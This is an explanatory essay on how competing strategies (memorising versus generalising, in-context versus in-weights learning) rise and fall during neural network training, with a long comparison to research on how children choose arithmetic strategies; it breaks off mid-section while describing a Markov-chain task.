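# How competing solution strategies rise and fall during neural network training, and which one wins

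## What it means for strategies to compete inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a picture or a passage of text into an output such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. There is usually more than one way to fit them. A network that labels pictures of birds can use the shape of the bird, or the fact that ducks usually appear in front of water. A network that adds numbers can memorize the sums in its examples or compute them. Each of these methods is a strategy. A network can contain several strategies at once, and the influence of each on the output can grow or shrink during training. Researchers call this competition and study what determines the outcome. The outcome matters in practice because a network that has learned the background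 instead of the bird can perform well on familiar pictures but fail on a duck photographed on a lawn.

### How training works

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. It is high when the outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. For a classifier the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a little the other way:

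w ← w − η × (gradient of the loss at w)

Here w stands for all the weights, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times, each time on a small batch of examples.

Many training runs use weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights. In its simplest form, it adds a term λw to the gradient, so a weight that doesn't help lower the loss drifts towards zero at a rate that depends on λ. Weights stay large only where the loss keeps pushing them away from zero.

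The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two runs with the same seed should match. A run with another seed starts from different weights and trains on the examples in a different order.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards instead of right answers. The network defines a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation (for a language model, an action is the next piece of text). After an action or a series of actions, the network receives a reward, which is a number. Training then makes actions more probable if they brought more reward than usual, and less probable if they brought less. The reward depends on the actions and not on how the network chose them, so two strategies that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same reward.

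### Attention heads and the induction head

Much of the evidence on competing strategies comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, expresses the stream at any layer as the sum of the original input and everything earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore split an output into contributions from separate components.

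An attention head is a component that moves information from one position to another. It computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream.

Attention heads can learn to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B and raises the probability of C, the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. The induction head then looks for positions that contain information about the current token,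 attends to C, and copies it into the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer cannot do this, because C and the second B start out with no information in common.

Copying of this sort is a simple form of in-context learning (ICL), in which a network solves a problem using examples in its input, without changing its weights. The opposite strategy is to store the answers in the weights during training. Several of the best experiments on competing strategies study these two.

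### Strategies, circuits and dominance

A strategy here means a way of getting from input to answer that observers can distinguish from other ways by its behaviour on suitable inputs. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out the strategy. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them.

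A network can keep a strategy while changing the circuit that carries it out, so a circuit's decline does not show that its strategy has declined. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three mid-sized language models at about ten points in training each. The ability to continue repeated patterns appeared early and stayed, but the heads behind it changed. Of the heads that were in either the first group to pass Xu's test for induction or the group that passed it at the end, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two heads with the strongest induction pattern at the start had lost it almost entirely by the end. The real turnover is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the test is based on where a head attends, and some heads that stopped passing it still contributed to the copying.

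A strategy is dominant if it decides the output when the strategies present in the network disagree. A working strategy can be present without being dominant. A strategy is transient if it rises and then declines during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) observed this in small transformers trained to predict sequences from a limited set of random processes. When the set was of intermediate size, the network learned to predict sequences from processes outside the set, but later lost that ability as it memorised the set.

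In grokking, a network first fits its training cases, typically through a memorising solution that stores them. It becomes good at unseen cases only long afterwards, when a generalising solution takes over and computes answers that also hold for new cases.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Suppose half a bird classifier's answers follow the bird and half follow the background. At least three quite different situations could produce this result.

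Both strategies may be active in one network on the same picture, with nearly equal influence. This is called coexistence, and the word "dominant" is meant for this case. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a long period of coexistence in small transformers that label handwritten characters. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, their network could read a label from the examples in the input, and it could also use character-label pairings stored in its weights to choose among the labels shown there. The second strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

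A network may also use one strategy on some inputs and another on others. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two sets of copying heads in the language model Llama-2-7b. Token heads copy text token by token, while concept heads copy whole words by meaning. Copying a string of nonsense depends on the token heads, and translating a list of words depends on the concept heads. Only one route can handle each of these tasks, so neither result shows that one route dominates the other. But the model could still copy plain English words with either set of heads disabled.

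The third possibility is that each network uses a single strategy but different runs settle on different ones, and the half-and-half score is an average across them. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a simplified transformer in which several circuits can solve the same task. The random starting weights determined which circuit won, with sharp boundaries between the starting points that favoured each. By contrast, when Singh and colleagues changed the seed for the starting weights, the switch between strategies happened at a different time but followed much the same course.

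A shift in the balance between strategies within one run needs to be explained by how training unfolds over time, while a difference between seeds needs to be explained by their starting points. Pooling the results can make either look like the other.

### Measuring which strategy is dominant

The most direct way to tell which strategy a network uses is a conflict test, a set of inputs on which two strategies give different answers. Singh and colleagues trained a network on inputs containing two labeled characters, and the network had to label a third character from the same class as one of them. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer correctly either by reading the label from the input or by remembering it. For the test, they swapped the two labels in the input. The network scores 1 if it gives the new label and 0 if it gives the one it memorized.

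The bird classifier, a hypothetical network that sorts pictures into waterbirds and landbirds, shows why such a test is necessary. In nearly all its training pictures, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A researcher makes 100 conflict pictures, half showing waterbirds on land and half showing landbirds on water, and tests the network on them at three points in training. The numbers are invented.

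| Point in training | Ordinary pictures: correct | Conflict pictures: answer follows the bird | Conflict pictures: answer follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 10 | 90 |
| Middle | 98% | 50 | 50 |
| Late | 98% | 88 | 12 |

The network changed from one strategy to the other after the early point, but its results on ordinary pictures alone would not reveal this. Guessing would also give the 50 out of 100 in the middle row, but a network that guessed would fail on ordinary pictures too. To tell coexistence from a division of labour, the researcher would have to check whether the 50 pictures the network classified by the bird have something in common, such as a bird that fills the frame. In the last row, the background strategy may still be intact even though it decided only 12 pictures, because the bird strategy may outweigh it. Testing whether a strategy is still present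 requires separate inputs that only that strategy can solve. Singh and colleagues also used such tests, including one with labels that made the stored pairings useless.

Researchers can also disable part of the network and see what changes, a method called ablation. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else disabled. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Ablation can also reveal a hidden strategy. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short loop of computer code as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models already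 had a meaning-based route, which verbatim copying had masked.

Ablation can understate a component's importance because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases in which removing one attention layer led another to increase its effect, so a component can matter a good deal in the intact network and still look dispensable. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that this compensation is usually incomplete, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that ablation still identifies them. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components and exact effect sizes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also notes that the choice between setting a component's output to zero and setting it to its average affects which components appear to be responsible.

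When a researcher can write down exactly what each pure strategy would answer, a third option is to compare the network's outputs with those answers. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, as groundwork for a Bayesian model of training. In one of their tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. All training sequences come from a fixed set of urns, and the number of urns is called the task diversity. The memorising predictor, M, infers which of the training urns the balls probably came from and predicts from the contents of those urns. The generalising predictor, G, ignores the set of urns and predicts from the colours seen so far, with one imaginary ball of each colour added to the count.

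Let h be the network's output and d a measure of distance between two sets of predictions. Then

r = (d(h,G) − d(h,M)) / d(G,M)

and the relative distance is (r + 1)/2. If the network matches G exactly, d(h,G) is zero and d(h,M) equals d(G,M), so r is −1 and the measure is 0. If it matches M, r is 1 and the measure is 1.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a sequence of ten balls has six reds. M assigns odds of 16 to 1 to the redder urn and a probability of about 0.765 to the next ball being red. G assigns a probability of 7/12, or about 0.583. If the network's output is 0.70, then r is (0.117 − 0.065)/0.181, or about 0.29, and the relative distance is 0.64, so the output is somewhat nearer to the memorising prediction.

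A value of 0.5 can mean that the network is midway between the predictors or that it is far from both, which is why Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances. The measure also becomes unreliable when M and G nearly agree. Gibson and colleagues, who used four ideal predictors, found that in part of their data the network resembled a memorising and a generalising predictor at once, because both were close to an even guess. But attention patterns inside the network changed along with its match to the predictors, which is good evidence that comparing outputs can track what happens inside, at least in networks this small.

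### What the strategies compete for

Nothing in a network tries to win. Competition means only that the growth of one strategy can take something away from another.

One thing strategies compete for is the gradient signal. With the standard loss for classifiers, the push on the correct label's score equals one minus the probability the network already gives that label. At a probability of 50%, the push is 0.5. Once the background alone has raised the probability to 99%, the push is 0.01, so a circuit for the bird's shape receives a fiftieth of the signal it would have received at 50%, except on the few pictures where the background misleads.

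Strategies also compete for weights. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so it cannot attend fully to both the previous token and its own position. Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies they studied conflicted over this in the first layer, though they shared the second. Weight decay also continually penalizes every circuit the network keeps.

Strategies also compete for control of the output. The network adds up their contributions, so for a duck on a lawn, the bird circuit might add 3 points to "waterbird" while the background circuit adds 2 to "landbird", and the answer is "waterbird". If the background circuit added 4 points instead, the answer would be "landbird". For a duck on a lake, both circuits favour "waterbird", so this change would not affect the answer.

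Research on children's learning suggests a practice account of which strategy wins, in which a strategy that has produced right answers becomes more likely to be used again. In the speed account, the strategy learned fastest wins, and Gibson and colleagues trace one boundary between memorising and generalising to such a race between circuits. In the efficiency account, the strategy that needs the smallest weights eventually wins. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that this happens because weight decay favours circuits that produce a strong output from small weights. Wurgaft and colleagues develop an evidence account, in which training trades off each strategy's fit to the data against its complexity. The interaction account comes from the work of Singh and colleagues. It holds that strategies both help and hinder one another, and that a strategy's success depends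 on which others are forming at the same time.

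## How children's strategies come and go: practice shifts the mix

In the practice account, success makes a strategy more likely to be used again. The account grew out of research on how children learn arithmetic, much of it by the psychologist Robert Siegler, and predates the experiments on grokking and in-context learning by decades. Arithmetic suits this research because a child can either work out a sum or remember it, and a researcher can ask the child which she did.

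### One counting method, or five

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) rejected the model of how first and second graders add small numbers that most researchers in the field had accepted since the early 1970s. In that model, children always start from the larger number and count up by the smaller, so 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. If children always add like this, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Siegler rejected the model even though, as he notes, this prediction had held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education.

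His evidence came from a 1987 study in which he timed children doing addition and asked them how they had solved each problem. When he averaged over all trials, the times once more rose in a straight line. But the children described five different approaches, most of them used at least three, and they reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. The timings supported the reports. The min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where a child reported the min strategy, but never as much as 40% on trials where the child reported anything else.

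Averaging can produce this illusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each count takes a second and so does remembering an answer. A child solves 6 + 1, 6 + 2 and 6 + 3 many times, using the min strategy a third of the time, counting everything from one a third of the time, and remembering the answer the rest of the time. The min strategy takes 1, 2 and 3 seconds, counting from one takes 7, 8 and 9, and remembering always takes 1. The averages are 3, 3.7 and 4.3 seconds, which form the straight line the min model predicts, even though the child uses the min strategy only a third of the time.

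### Overlapping waves

Siegler's alternative is the overlapping waves theory, which holds that a child of any age has several strategies for the same kind of problem. With experience, the child gradually changes how often they use each one and adds new ones, but keeps using the old ones long after better ones have appeared. The frequencies of the strategies, plotted against age, form overlapping waves, whereas a stage theory would produce a staircase. Siegler and Campbell, in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures*, observe that a child often changes strategy between occasions only minutes apart.

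The pattern also appears in older children and harder problems. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) gave Italian third and fifth graders subtractions such as 34 − 18, in two experiments with roughly 160 children each. Third graders counted more, while fifth graders more often remembered the answer or split the numbers into convenient parts. But both grades used every strategy, and the difficulty and layout of a problem affected which one they chose.

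A new strategy can spread quickly when the old ones become too laborious. Siegler and Eric Jenkins found nine 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no knowledge of the min strategy and gave them seven additions a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine discovered it, some within the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some children could explain why the new method was better, while others said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which take a long time to count from one but are easy with the min strategy. Within two sessions, the strategy's share of the trials that involved counting rose from 15% to 65%, and it stayed high when ordinary problems returned.

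### How a sum moves from counting to memory

Siegler and Jeff Shrager built the distribution of associations model in 1984 to explain why the mix shifts. In the model, each problem is linked to every possible answer, right or wrong, by an association of some strength. A child given a sum first tries to remember the answer. The chance that a particular answer comes to mind equals its strength divided by the total strength of all answers to that problem. The child states the answer only if its strength exceeds a confidence criterion, a threshold that the simulation resets for each problem. Otherwise the child may try to remember again or use a slower backup strategy such as counting. Whatever answer the child states becomes more strongly associated with the problem.

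The table shows this process for 3 + 5, using invented strengths. Each time a child states an answer, that answer's association with the problem grows by 0.02. For simplicity, the confidence criterion stays at 0.40. Both children give 50 answers. The careful child says 8 in 45 of them, 7 in three and 9 in two. The careless child says 8 in only 25, 7 in 15 and 9 in ten.

| Answer to 3 + 5 | Strength before practice | After careful practice | After careless practice |
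|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Chance that 8 comes to mind | 38% | 75% | 46% |

Before practice, no answer exceeds the criterion, so both children count. Once the careful child has answered "8" thirteen times, that answer's strength reaches 0.41 and she can start to state it from memory. By the end, she does so on 75% of first attempts, and the careless child does so on 46%. If he answered "7" once more, that wrong answer would also exceed the criterion, and he would sometimes state it from memory.

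Practice at counting therefore leads children to count less, and the better they count, the sooner they stop. Consistent with this, Siegler (1988) reports that children who carry out backup strategies accurately also tend to retrieve correct answers more often, whether in subtraction, addition or word identification. Multiplication errors also fit this account. When children multiply by repeated addition, their typical error is to add one time too many or too few, so 8 × 4 gives 36 or 28, and they make the same errors when they later answer from memory.

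The 1984 model always begins with memory, but in ASCM, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model that Siegler and Christopher Shipley published in 1995, memory competes with the other strategies from the start. Each strategy has a strength that depends on how fast and accurate it has been on all problems, on problems with similar features, and on the particular problem. The chance of choosing a strategy is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. If the strengths on 3 + 5 are 5 for memory, 4 for the min strategy and 1 for counting from one, the child chooses them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. If practice then raises memory's strength to 15 and leaves the others unchanged, the shares become 75%, 20% and 5%, so the min strategy's share halves even though its strength is the same.

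How well a strategy has worked on a particular problem explains some of children's seemingly odd preferences. Young children use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they often count from one. The min strategy needs a tenth as many counts as counting from one on 9 + 1, and half as many on 5 + 5. But young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than to start at one, so on 5 + 5 the fewer counts may not make up for the extra time and errors.

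A new strategy has no track record, so a rule based on past success would rarely select it. An earlier version of the simulation, which Siegler described in 1988, addressed this by giving new strategies "novelty points" that faded with experience, but it still could not invent strategies.

### Where new strategies come from

*SCADS* (Shrager and Siegler, 1998) added a discovery process to ASCM. Practice frees attention that a familiar strategy used to require (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*), and SCADS uses that attention to review the steps of the last solution. If it finds a redundant sequence of steps, it proposes a version of the strategy without them. If a strategy works better in a particular order, it proposes always using that order. A filter then rejects any proposal that fails to represent both numbers and include both in the sum. With these additions, the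 simulation found the same strategies as children, in the same sequence, without trying faulty ones.

The filter is the weak point because it contains much of the knowledge of addition that the child is supposed to be acquiring. In *Two Plus Three Is Five*, Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) built a simulation without a filter. It learns by reinforcement, trying small steps and adjusting its preferences by the difference between the actual and predicted reward. It begins with a correct but slow way of adding on the fingers and a weak habit of continuing to count. Occasionally it continues counting past the first number towards the total, which saves time and usually gives the right answer. Later it learns to skip counting out the larger number. Over 100 runs, the simulation moved through the main strategies in roughly the order children do. Its error rate was 13.4%, against about 15%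 for the children, and it didn't make the conceptual errors that the filter was meant to prevent. This was a small test, with sums no higher than 5, but it suggests that the filter is unnecessary.

### Ninety-eight children over eight weeks

For a long time, the waves had been drawn but not shown statistically. Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues (2012), in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning*, tested for them in 98 children learning single-digit multiplication. The researchers recorded the children's strategies and accuracy once a week for eight weeks.

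Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, sets out the statistical model behind the study. It orders the strategies from least to most advanced, for example from guessing through finger counting and repeated addition to memory. Each child has a position f on a single scale of advancement, with a starting point and a weekly rate of progress of her own. Thresholds τ divide the scale between neighbouring strategies. In a simplified form, the probability of using strategy j is

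P(j) = Φ(τ_j − f) − Φ(τ_(j−1) − f)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With three strategies and invented thresholds at −1 and 1, a child who moves steadily up the scale changes as follows:

| Position f | Finger counting | Repeated addition | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 84% | 16% | under 1% |
| 0 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | under 1% | 16% | 84% |

A child's use of repeated addition rises and then falls, although the child's position only increases. A single cause can therefore produce both the rise and the decline of a wave.

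The model fitted the children's data, and Van der Ven and colleagues concluded that it confirmed the overlapping waves. Children's starting level and rate of progress in strategy use were both strongly related to their starting level and rate of progress in accuracy. Working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds, predicted both how mature a child's strategies were and how accurately she answered. The researchers had expected this because a child with poor working memory has less chance to form the associations that allow her to stop counting, and makes more slips in whatever procedure she uses.

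This is good evidence that strategy use is mixed and drifts in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence that a strategy goes through a full rise and fall within one child. The formula makes every middle strategy rise and fall if a child progresses far enough, but according to Boom the estimated progress over the eight weeks was modest, so most individual curves bent only slightly. Boom also warns that group trends need not resemble individual ones. If every child switched abruptly from counting to memory, but each in a different week, the group average would still change smoothly. The study partly addresses this problem by modelling each child's course separately. It does not test why children advance, and an explanation other than practice could produce the same ordered drift.

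Children need not move through strategies in a fixed order. In a later study, *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, de Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019) asked 66 children of about 11 which way the last gear in a chain would turn. The children's strategies ranged from tracing the motion gear by gear to checking whether the number of gears was even. The same statistical approach fitted the data, even though children sometimes returned to an earlier strategy or skipped one.

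### The Unified Model of Arithmetic

The most recent model in this line covers whole numbers, fractions and decimals together. Braithwaite and Siegler, in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, represent procedures as rules, including faulty rules that omit a step or apply a procedure where it doesn't belong. Each feature of a problem, such as "addition" or "two fractions", has a weight linking it to each rule. The activation A of a rule is the average of its weights for the features present, and the probability of choosing rule r is

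P(r) = e^(gA(r)) / Σ e^(gA(k))

where the sum runs over all the rules that could apply. The parameter g sets how strongly past experience governs the choice. If a correct rule has an activation of 60 and a faulty one 20, a simulated child with g = 0.05 chooses the correct rule 88% of the time, and one with g = 0.01 only 60%.

After a correct answer, every weight between the problem's features and the rules used to solve it rises by 1. The association between the problem and its answer also rises by 1 if memory covers that problem. After a wrong answer, the association with the answer still rises by between 0 and 0.5, depending on the simulated child. A simulated child whose retrieval threshold averages 4 has an even chance of recalling an answer after only about four correct solutions, though the rule for stating a recalled answer must still be chosen over counting.

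Braithwaite and Siegler ran 1,000 simulated students through 3,222 problems from a textbook series for grades one to six. The students' accuracy in single-digit addition rose from 92.5% at the end of first grade to 98.3% at the end of sixth, mainly because they relied more on memory, which was more accurate than counting. Braithwaite and Siegler chose parameter values that gave reasonable results in early trials, but they used the same values for every kind of arithmetic, which made it hard to tailor the model to each result.

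Errors in fraction arithmetic are evidence that practice, rather than difficulty, shapes children's choice of strategy. Children make more errors on 3/5 × 1/5 than on 3/5 × 1/4. The procedure is the same for both, so intrinsic difficulty cannot explain the difference. Equal denominators make addition easier, but textbooks rarely include them in multiplication problems. A child who has learned to associate equal denominators with addition will tend to use the addition procedure when multiplying.

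### Can children report their strategies, and are the strategies distinct?

Nearly all this evidence depends on children's descriptions of what they did. Caviola and colleagues note that such reports may miss fast, automatic processes and favour whatever is most noticeable. In response, researchers have run choice/no-choice experiments, in which children solve some problems freely and others with a prescribed strategy. This lets researchers measure each strategy's speed and accuracy independently of where children choose to use it. Caviola and colleagues collected free descriptions in one experiment and offered a list of strategies in the other, and found the same broad differences between age groups with both methods.

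A study by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern shows that children's reports of their own strategies can be wrong. They gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, which need no calculation because the answer is A. If a child answered within four seconds with no visible calculation, they counted it as use of the shortcut, whatever the child said. Before first reporting the shortcut, almost 90% of the children had already used it while claiming to have calculated. On the trial where a child first did this, the average solution time fell from about 12 seconds to under 3. Without the timings, the researchers would have dated the change too late and missed the delay in the children's awareness of it.

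The more serious objection is that the strategies may not be separate. Siegler and Stern counted five approaches to these problems, but Siegler and Roberto Araya's simulation of the results, SCADS*, needed only two, full calculation and the shortcut. The other three patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted calculation at different points. Hansen and colleagues go further and propose that children assemble solutions from smaller parts as they work. On 13% of trials, their simulation recalled the larger number without counting it out, then finished with the old procedure. An observer could easily classify this hybrid as the old strategy.

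I think this casts more doubt on the number of strategies than on the theory of waves. Even if the count of five is a product of how the behaviour was coded, the children still used a mix of behaviours, and that mix still changed gradually.

The same caution applies to a circuit diagram of a network, where the number of strategies also depends on how finely one divides the computation.

### What carries over to networks

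Averages hide mixtures of strategies in networks, just as they do in children. A loss curve can fall smoothly while one strategy replaces another. Conflict tests help show which strategy a network is using, much as trial-by-trial reports do for a child. As in children, strategies can overlap for a long time, at least in the small transformers where Singh and colleagues found two active together for millions of training sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the mix of strategies in transformers as a sensible response to experience, an explanation also applied to children.

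In ASCM, a child chooses one strategy for each problem, and only that strategy adds to its track record. A neural network has no such step. All the circuits that respond to an input contribute to the output, and gradient descent changes all of them at once. Even a circuit that had little influence on the answer can change a lot.

The size of the change also differs. In the Unified Model of Arithmetic, a correct answer adds 1 to the relevant weights, however likely the child was to pick the right rule. In a classifier, the change shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right label, so one successful circuit can leave another without the training signal it needs to grow. In the models of children, a successful strategy reduces how often an older one is chosen, as memory did to the min strategy on 3 + 5, but doesn't weaken it. This helps explain why old strategies survive in children,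 but it gives no reason to expect the same in a network, where training can overwrite or shrink the weights.

Children also have an explicit fallback, which is to count when no remembered answer passes the confidence criterion. A standard classifier produces its output in one pass, however weak the memorised answer, with no such test or second attempt. Training might produce a circuit that takes over when another's output is uncertain, but gradient descent does not supply one from the start.

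Remembering an answer helps a child because it is faster than counting, but one pass through a standard network takes the same time whichever circuit decides the answer. In the speed account of networks, speed means how fast training builds a strategy, not how fast the strategy runs.

Finally, children work out answers by counting and then store them in memory. In ordinary supervised training, the data supply the answers, so a network can memorise sums it has never been able to compute. This may be why children typically compute answers before they remember them, while networks often memorise first and learn to compute later, as in grokking. Gibson and colleagues did find networks that followed the children's order, losing a general solution as they memorised. On the training cases, however, memorised and computed answers can be equally correct, in which case a record of past success cannot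 distinguish between the two strategies.

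## The strategy learned fastest wins

Two strategies that fit the training cases equally well can take very different numbers of steps to learn. In the speed account, the strategy that becomes useful first wins because it takes over the output, which slows the growth of the other.

### How a small lead grows

Gibson and colleagues explain the feedback with a mixture of two circuits. Circuit A gives the correct answer a probability a, circuit B gives it a probability b, and a gate g between 0 and 1 sets how much each circuit counts. The network's probability for the correct answer is then

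p = g·a + (1 − g)·b

and its loss is −log p. Differentiating the loss gives the push that gradient descent exerts on each quantity:

push on g = (a − b)/p

push on a = g/p

push on b = (1 − g)/p

The gate moves towards whichever circuit is currently better. If that is A, then A's gradient grows and B's shrinks, so A improves faster and the gate moves further towards A. None of the three formulas depends on how good a circuit could eventually become.

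The following run uses invented numbers. A has a ceiling of 0.80 and B has a ceiling of 0.95, but A starts slightly ahead. In each round, g changes by 2(a − b) but stays between 0 and 1. Circuit A closes a fraction 0.2g of the gap to its ceiling, and B closes a fraction 0.2(1 − g) of its gap. The run leaves out the factor 1/p, which speeds up or slows down all three quantities alike.

| Round | Gate g | Circuit A | Circuit B |
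|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Much later | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

In the first round, B narrows A's lead because it has more room to improve. But the gate has already moved to 0.60, and from then on A's lead widens. By round 6, B receives no gradient, and the network ends up at 0.80 when it could have reached 0.95.

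This only works if the gate moves faster than the circuits learn, as Gibson and colleagues also state. If g changes by 0.2(a − b) per round instead, B overtakes A in the fourth round and the gate drifts towards B. In a real network, the gate may not close completely, so the trailing circuit may keep a small gradient and recover later.

### Gradient starvation

Even without a gate, one strategy can use up the gradient signal that another needs, as the background did in the bird classifier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case where the most frequent features in the training examples slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, as the untrained network represents it, and z₂ the trained network's response to another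 feature. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves that when two features overlap slightly in the same examples and the first is stronger, strengthening the first further makes the trained network respond less to the second. The proof assumes a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model, trained with the usual loss for classifiers.

The paper's simplest experiment uses two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them, using both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points even though the loss was almost zero. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser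 all failed to bring back the curve.

Replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method called spectral decoupling, did bring it back. This penalty keeps the network from becoming ever more confident based on one coordinate, so some error remains for the other coordinate to reduce. The data still allowed the straight line, which suggests that the network had ignored the vertical coordinate for lack of a training signal.

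*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tests this more directly by tracking gradients in networks that combine several kinds of input. When all inputs shared one error signal, the dominant kind quickly reduced the error, and the gradient reaching the weaker, visual part of the network died away early in training. Adding separate error signals kept the weaker part learning.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers. It argues that syntax dominates the early updates because the loss curves more steeply along the directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning. This is weaker support for starvation, because the argument uses a quadratic approximation in which the error along each direction shrinks independently of the others. In that approximation, meaning is slow to learn, but learning syntax doesn't slow it further.

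### Why shared pathways learn faster

Starvation explains how a strategy learned quickly hinders one learned slowly, but not why one is learned faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, identify reuse as one cause. They studied networks that only multiply and add, with switches that turn pathways on or off for each input. The task was to map any of M input domains to any of M output domains, giving M² routes. A network can build a separate pathway for every route or send many routes through a shared one.

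If P routes share a hidden layer, the strength B₂ of that layer and the strength B₁ of the input and output layers grow as

dB₂/dt ∝ (P/M²) · B₁² · E

dB₁/dt ∝ (√P/M²) · B₁ · B₂ · E

where E is the error that remains. With ten domains on each side, there are 100 routes. Starting from the same weights, the hidden layer of a pathway that all 100 share grows 100 times as fast as that of a pathway with one route, and its outer layers grow 10 times as fast. If both kinds of pathway are present in one network, the shared one removes most of the error before the others have got going.

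Saxe and colleagues tested this by leaving some routes out of training. Once they trained each input domain with about 40% of the output domains, the network also handled the untrained routes almost perfectly. This held for handwritten digits and small photographs as well as for their toy data. The result depended on small starting weights. With large ones, the network still learned the trained routes but failed on the others, because it could fit the data using its random initial features and never formed a shared representation.

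*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ordinary networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. One task in the paper had two solutions. The network could check whether the first two coordinates differed (the XOR rule), or it could make a straight cut along the third coordinate, where a gap of 2Δ separated the classes. The paper calculated how long each solution would take to learn, and the simulated networks learned whichever was faster. This was the XOR solution when Δ was below √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the straight cut when Δ was above it. A general preference for simple rules would not predict that networks learn XOR when a single straight cut is enough.

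### Memorising or generalising from Markov chains

The best evidence for the speed account comes from a task introduced in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). The task uses Markov chains, which are random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Park and colleagues drew a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

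Suppose the current state is A. A network can generalise from single-state statistics by counting how often each state has appeared in the sequence, or from pair statistics by counting which states have followed A. A memorising network uses either kind of count to identify which stored chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's probabilities for what follows A. Both memorising strategies fail on chains outside the training set.

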